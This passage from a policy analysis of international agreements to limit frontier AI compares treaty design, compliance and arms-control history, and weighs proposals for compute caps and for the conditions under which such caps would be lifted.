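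A limit on training compute would need a similar rule. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a developer staying just under a fixed limit could train a model that would originally have needed eight times the permitted compute. The Council of Europe's AI treaty is called a framework convention, but amendments take effect only once every party has accepted them.

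The United States and China would probably each insist on a veto over changes to a compute limit. A fast amendment procedure would then spare them new ratifications, but they would still have to agree with each other. The draft treaty on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues reflects this. An executive council would govern the agreement, and the compute thresholds could change after it took effect. The council would start small, with the two countries as its first members, so that it could respond quickly.

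American courts might not enforce such changes. In 2006 a federal appeals court treated Montreal Protocol members' decisions on exemptions for a pesticide as political commitments, not American law.

In arms control, states have sometimes begun with small steps that make their behaviour easier to predict. Thirty-five countries from both sides of the Cold War promised in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 to announce large military exercises three weeks ahead. In Stockholm in 1986, they doubled the notice period, included smaller exercises and accepted a few inspections a year that they could not refuse. Four years later, the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact limited their tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe.

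An incident channel and shared test methods between the United States and China would resemble the steps of 1975. But Europe took 15 years to get from those steps to limits, and most of the progress came after Gorbachev took power in 1985. The early steps may have helped bring about the limits or merely come before them.

### Whether shallow agreements deepen with time

States comply with most of their treaties, usually without the threat of punishment. Some scholars conclude that violations mostly come from vague wording, weak administration or economic shocks, and that clearer rules, technical help and openness can fix them. If so, governments could start with an easy agreement and add to it as they gain experience.

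Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996) compares this reasoning to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes. An orchestra that rehearses less can still make few mistakes if it plays easier music.

Their model of a trade treaty shows why deeper agreements need more enforcement. Two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to reduce them, and either can gain for a while by cheating. If the treaty cuts tariffs by 5%, each country can deter the other from cheating by threatening to suspend the treaty for two rounds. With deeper cuts, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. Even a threat to end the treaty permanently can support a cut of only about 37%.

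The nuclear agreements of the 1970s fit this argument. SALT II, signed in 1979, allowed the superpowers to increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70%, roughly what both had already planned. Trade rules did deepen, but enforcement also grew stronger. Before 1995, a country that lost a trade case could block the ruling. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO), a ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

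Enforcement can also weaken. In December 2019 the WTO's appeals body lost the quorum it needed to hear cases, because the United States had blocked new appointments. A country that lost a case could then leave it undecided by appealing.

From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but average discharges were 3 to 30 times the legal limit. Governments then required oil tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Port officials could check for the tanks and detain a ship without the right certificate. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Almost all tankers complied, although the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. Rules about AI chips are likewise easier to enforce than rules about what developers do with them, provided that someone can withhold something valuable from violators.

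Downs and colleagues also dispute the success of the Mediterranean clean-up, one of Haas's main examples of expert influence. They argue that governments reached consensus by dropping any meaningful limit on dumping, and that pollution then increased.

They concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement has. States can therefore make deeper agreements without harsher penalties if cheating becomes less attractive, as it did when companies developed substitutes for CFCs. But nothing in the record so far suggests that AI agreements deepen with time alone. Governments could easily keep the promises they made at the Bletchley summit, and by the New Delhi summit they were promising less.

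### Overlapping bodies

Governments can also spread their work over several bodies. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that AI will be governed by a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions, rather than a single global one. Governments could then make progress on science, standards and security at the same time, with different partners for each, without waiting for a treaty. They could also experiment with how they govern. *New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance* (De Búrca, Keohane and Sabel, 2013) describes a form of governance built on wide participation and continual revision of the rules.

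The drawback is forum shopping, in which a government takes an issue to whichever body suits it. In 2018 the UN General Assembly set up two competing groups on cyber security, an American-backed one for 25 countries and a Russian-backed one open to all. Governments sometimes pick a stronger forum. In the 1980s the United States moved patents and copyright from a specialised UN agency into trade talks because it could link them to tariffs there.

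AI has at least four tracks:

| Track | US and China | Main contribution | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Both are UN members; the US opposed the panel | Yearly scientific report | No duties on developers |
| AI summits | Both signed at Bletchley and New Delhi | Shared statements, plan for risk thresholds | No thresholds adopted |
| G7 Hiroshima process | US only | Code of conduct, public reports by companies | No Chinese government role |
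| US-China dialogue | Both | Planned incident channel | No public definition of an incident |

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, adopted its code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has collected reports on it since 2025, and about 20 organisations took part in the first round. The companies write these reports themselves, but the G7 process is the only one of the four tracks that regularly asks them for evidence.

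When several sets of talks are under way, a government can refuse a demand in one without appearing to refuse cooperation. The United States can reject a UN role and point to its talks with China. China can support the UN, where it faces no limits, and avoid the narrower groups that might propose limits.

The tracks would be more useful if governments carried ideas from one to another. In 2025 the OECD published a common format for reporting AI incidents, with 29 criteria. American and Chinese officials could adapt it for their channel, although China isn't an OECD member and might prefer a format it had helped write. The Seoul plan for risk thresholds is less encouraging, since no other track has turned it into a rule between governments.

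### How international organisations die

Many international organisations end, despite their reputation for permanence. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) found that of 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005, 218, or 39%, had ceased to exist by 2015. Half of those ended within 20 years of their founding. Successors replaced 61, members dissolved 58, 48 became inactive, 40 merged with or joined another body, and only four reached an expiry date.

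Deaths of organisations rose around the world wars and after the Cold War. Organisations with more members were less likely to die, though this may be because successful organisations attract more members. Leaving aside organisations that merged or had a successor, her estimates imply that a security body was about 80% more likely to die in a given year than an economic one, while a technical or scientific body was about half as likely to die as an economic one. In the First World War and the decade after it, both security bodies in her data died, but only 2 of the 19 technical ones did.

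A technical name may therefore help the network of AI testing institutes survive. But Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted only organisations with at least three member states and a permanent secretariat, and left out those that another organisation had created. These criteria exclude the US-China dialogue and the UN's AI panel, so her figures are only a rough guide to how long such arrangements last.

Organisations can also stop working without shutting down. Julia Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, classified international economic organisations since 1950 by whether they still met and made progress towards their goals. About 52% were alive and 10% were dead. The other 38% were "zombies", which kept their offices open and held some meetings but achieved little. Organisations that could attract good staff and let them act independently were more likely to stay alive. The location of the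 headquarters also mattered, because it affected whether talented people wanted to work there.

In a policy brief, Gray suggests comparing an organisation's current meetings and activity with its past levels. This would be a fairer test of whether the AI institutes' network is hollowing out than its change of name. If its members ran fewer joint tests each year, or tested only older models, the network would be in decline even if every member stayed.

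International organisations seldom end because one member leaves. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, studied withdrawals from 1815 to 2014. One in six withdrawals was followed by the end of the organisation, but the risk rose only when a larger share of the members left, not when any single state did. The League of Nations, for example, shrank from 58 members to 23 before it dissolved in 1946.

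Organisations were more likely to survive after the strongest state in a region left, often because the remaining members made reforms and the state came back. The United States would probably do more damage by leaving an agreement on frontier AI, because most of the leading developers would no longer be subject to the limits. When it leaves a health organisation, other countries can replace some of its money.

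A member's departure can also end an organisation's work without ending the organisation. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni describes how Germany withdrew in November 1936 from the agreements governing several European rivers. The commissions for the Elbe, the Oder and the Danube never met again, though nobody dissolved them.

### How four arms treaties ended

| Treaty | In force | How it ended | Main cause |
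|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | Japan gave two years' notice | A rising power rejected its smaller share |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 | The US gave six months' notice | New rivals outside the treaty, and new technology |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988–2019 | The US withdrew | Russian cheating, with China outside the treaty |
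| New START | 2011–2026 | It expired | Inspections had stopped and nobody had agreed on a replacement |

The Washington treaty capped battleships and aircraft carriers, so the naval powers competed in cruisers until they limited those as well in 1930. A cap on training compute could similarly push developers towards better methods. The naval powers also cheated a lot. Downs and colleagues report that two American carriers exceeded the 33,000-ton limit by about 3,000 tons, and that a Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than announced. But the treaty survived these violations and ended only when Japan would no longer accept a smaller fleet than Britain and the United States.

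Perkovich writes in *No Losers* that Russia was complying with the ABM Treaty when the United States left it. American officials wanted to build defences against missiles from countries such as North Korea and Iran, which the treaty didn't bind. Perkovich also thinks cheating can be a sign that a treaty needs adjusting, because a party will be tempted to cheat or leave if the military balance shifts against it. Russia may have believed this had happened under the INF Treaty.

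Inspections under New START stopped before the treaty's limits ended. Both countries paused inspections during the Covid-19 pandemic. Russia then refused to resume them, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine. Wasil and colleagues note that both countries still promised to respect the limits on warheads, although neither could inspect the other. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two presidents had already used in 2021.

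### Whether arms control fails when states need it most

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control must fail between hostile states because they can agree only once their quarrel has eased, when they need an agreement least. Dodge (2026) argues similarly in *Enduring Arms Control Myths* that negotiations don't improve relations by themselves, and that the United States keeps to treaties that its adversaries ignore when they become inconvenient. She points out that the Soviet Union greatly increased its number of nuclear warheads after signing the ABM Treaty.

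Perkovich replies to the sceptics that political relations and arms control can improve together, with progress in each helping the other. In January 1967, during the Vietnam War, President Johnson wrote to the Soviet premier that both countries were about to spend "colossal" sums on missile defences and new missiles without becoming safer. The letter began the process that led to the missile agreements of 1972.

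Colin Gray's claim fits deep agreements better than shallow ones. The superpowers agreed on a hotline, the non-proliferation treaty and the first limits on missiles while they were still hostile, but none of these required either to give up much. They agreed to destroy large numbers of weapons only between 1987 and 1991, when relations were improving fast. His claim is hard to disprove, because a sceptic can treat any successful negotiation as evidence that the two states weren't very hostile. For the United States and China, it implies that an incident channel is possible now but a cap on compute will not be possible until relations improve.

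### When to lift a limit on AI

Many people who want to limit AI also want its benefits later, whereas nobody signed the Biological Weapons Convention hoping to build such weapons safely one day. Governments will therefore want to know when a limit on AI will end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) discusses "relaxation conditions", meaning what should happen before governments raise a cap on training compute. None of the older treaties in his survey specifies the circumstances in which its limits would no longer be needed.

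Finke judges possible conditions by four tests. A condition should track the real danger (accuracy), be easy to judge (verifiability), leave states enough freedom that they aren't driven to break the agreement (sovereignty), and resemble something that has worked before (precedent). He gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty.

| Condition for lifting the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
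|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state invokes extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

He rates only one condition, progress in safety, as highly accurate, but experts disagree on how to measure it. People could also manipulate the conditions. A company that wanted the cap lifted could try to meet the wording of a test without reducing the danger, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents on purpose.

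Finke therefore proposes reversing the order of the Vienna convention. Because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion, the agreement would impose the limits at once and set the conditions for lifting them later. It would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

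This gives a lot of power to any member that wants the limit to lapse. Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries take part, which makes 33 members. Even if each independently had a 98% chance of accepting the new conditions, the chance that all of them would accept is only 51%. He suggests that approval by a smaller group could be enough. An expiry date also gives developers a date to prepare for. If their available compute doubled every year, they would have 32 times as much after five years, which is a good reason to raise the cap gradually, as Finke intends.

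The London naval treaty of 1936 included a different kind of condition. It limited battleships to 35,000 tons but let its members build larger ones if a country outside the treaty did. The members raised the limit to 45,000 tons in 1938, after Japan refused to say what it was building. The clause kept the treaty in force a little longer, but by then the treaty did little to restrain anyone.

Finke would also let a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. If a country outside the agreement acquired enough chips to catch up, members could leave in time to stay ahead. Four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements, so most require longer.

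But members would get only four months' warning of each other's departure. A member that needed six months to prepare a large training run would start two months behind, or more if the departing member had prepared in secret. Members may also dispute whether a withdrawal is valid, as members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have done since North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. Finke would leave the clause out if no outside country could realistically catch up.

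Scher and colleagues also propose stages, but theirs lead up to a full ban on developing superintelligence, which would last as long as necessary, possibly for decades. Finke reports that their conditions for lifting the ban include a scientific consensus on how to control superintelligence, strong safeguards against misuse and the spread of the technology, and a cautious development project under global monitoring.

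The two designs would differ most if members disagreed about whether it was safe to continue, because Finke's limit would then lapse while the ban stayed in place. A government that fears being trapped would find the five-year agreement easier to sign, but its limits could expire with nothing agreed to replace them, as New START's did. The open-ended ban avoids that danger but gives a government that changes its mind more reason to cheat.

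Building up to a ban in stages also takes time. The ozone treaties began with a convention that set no limits, and it took members six years to set limits and bring the first tightening of them into force. Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring will become harder as chips spread and more companies learn to make them. Governments that might want a ban later would therefore have to start tracking chips well before they could agree on one.
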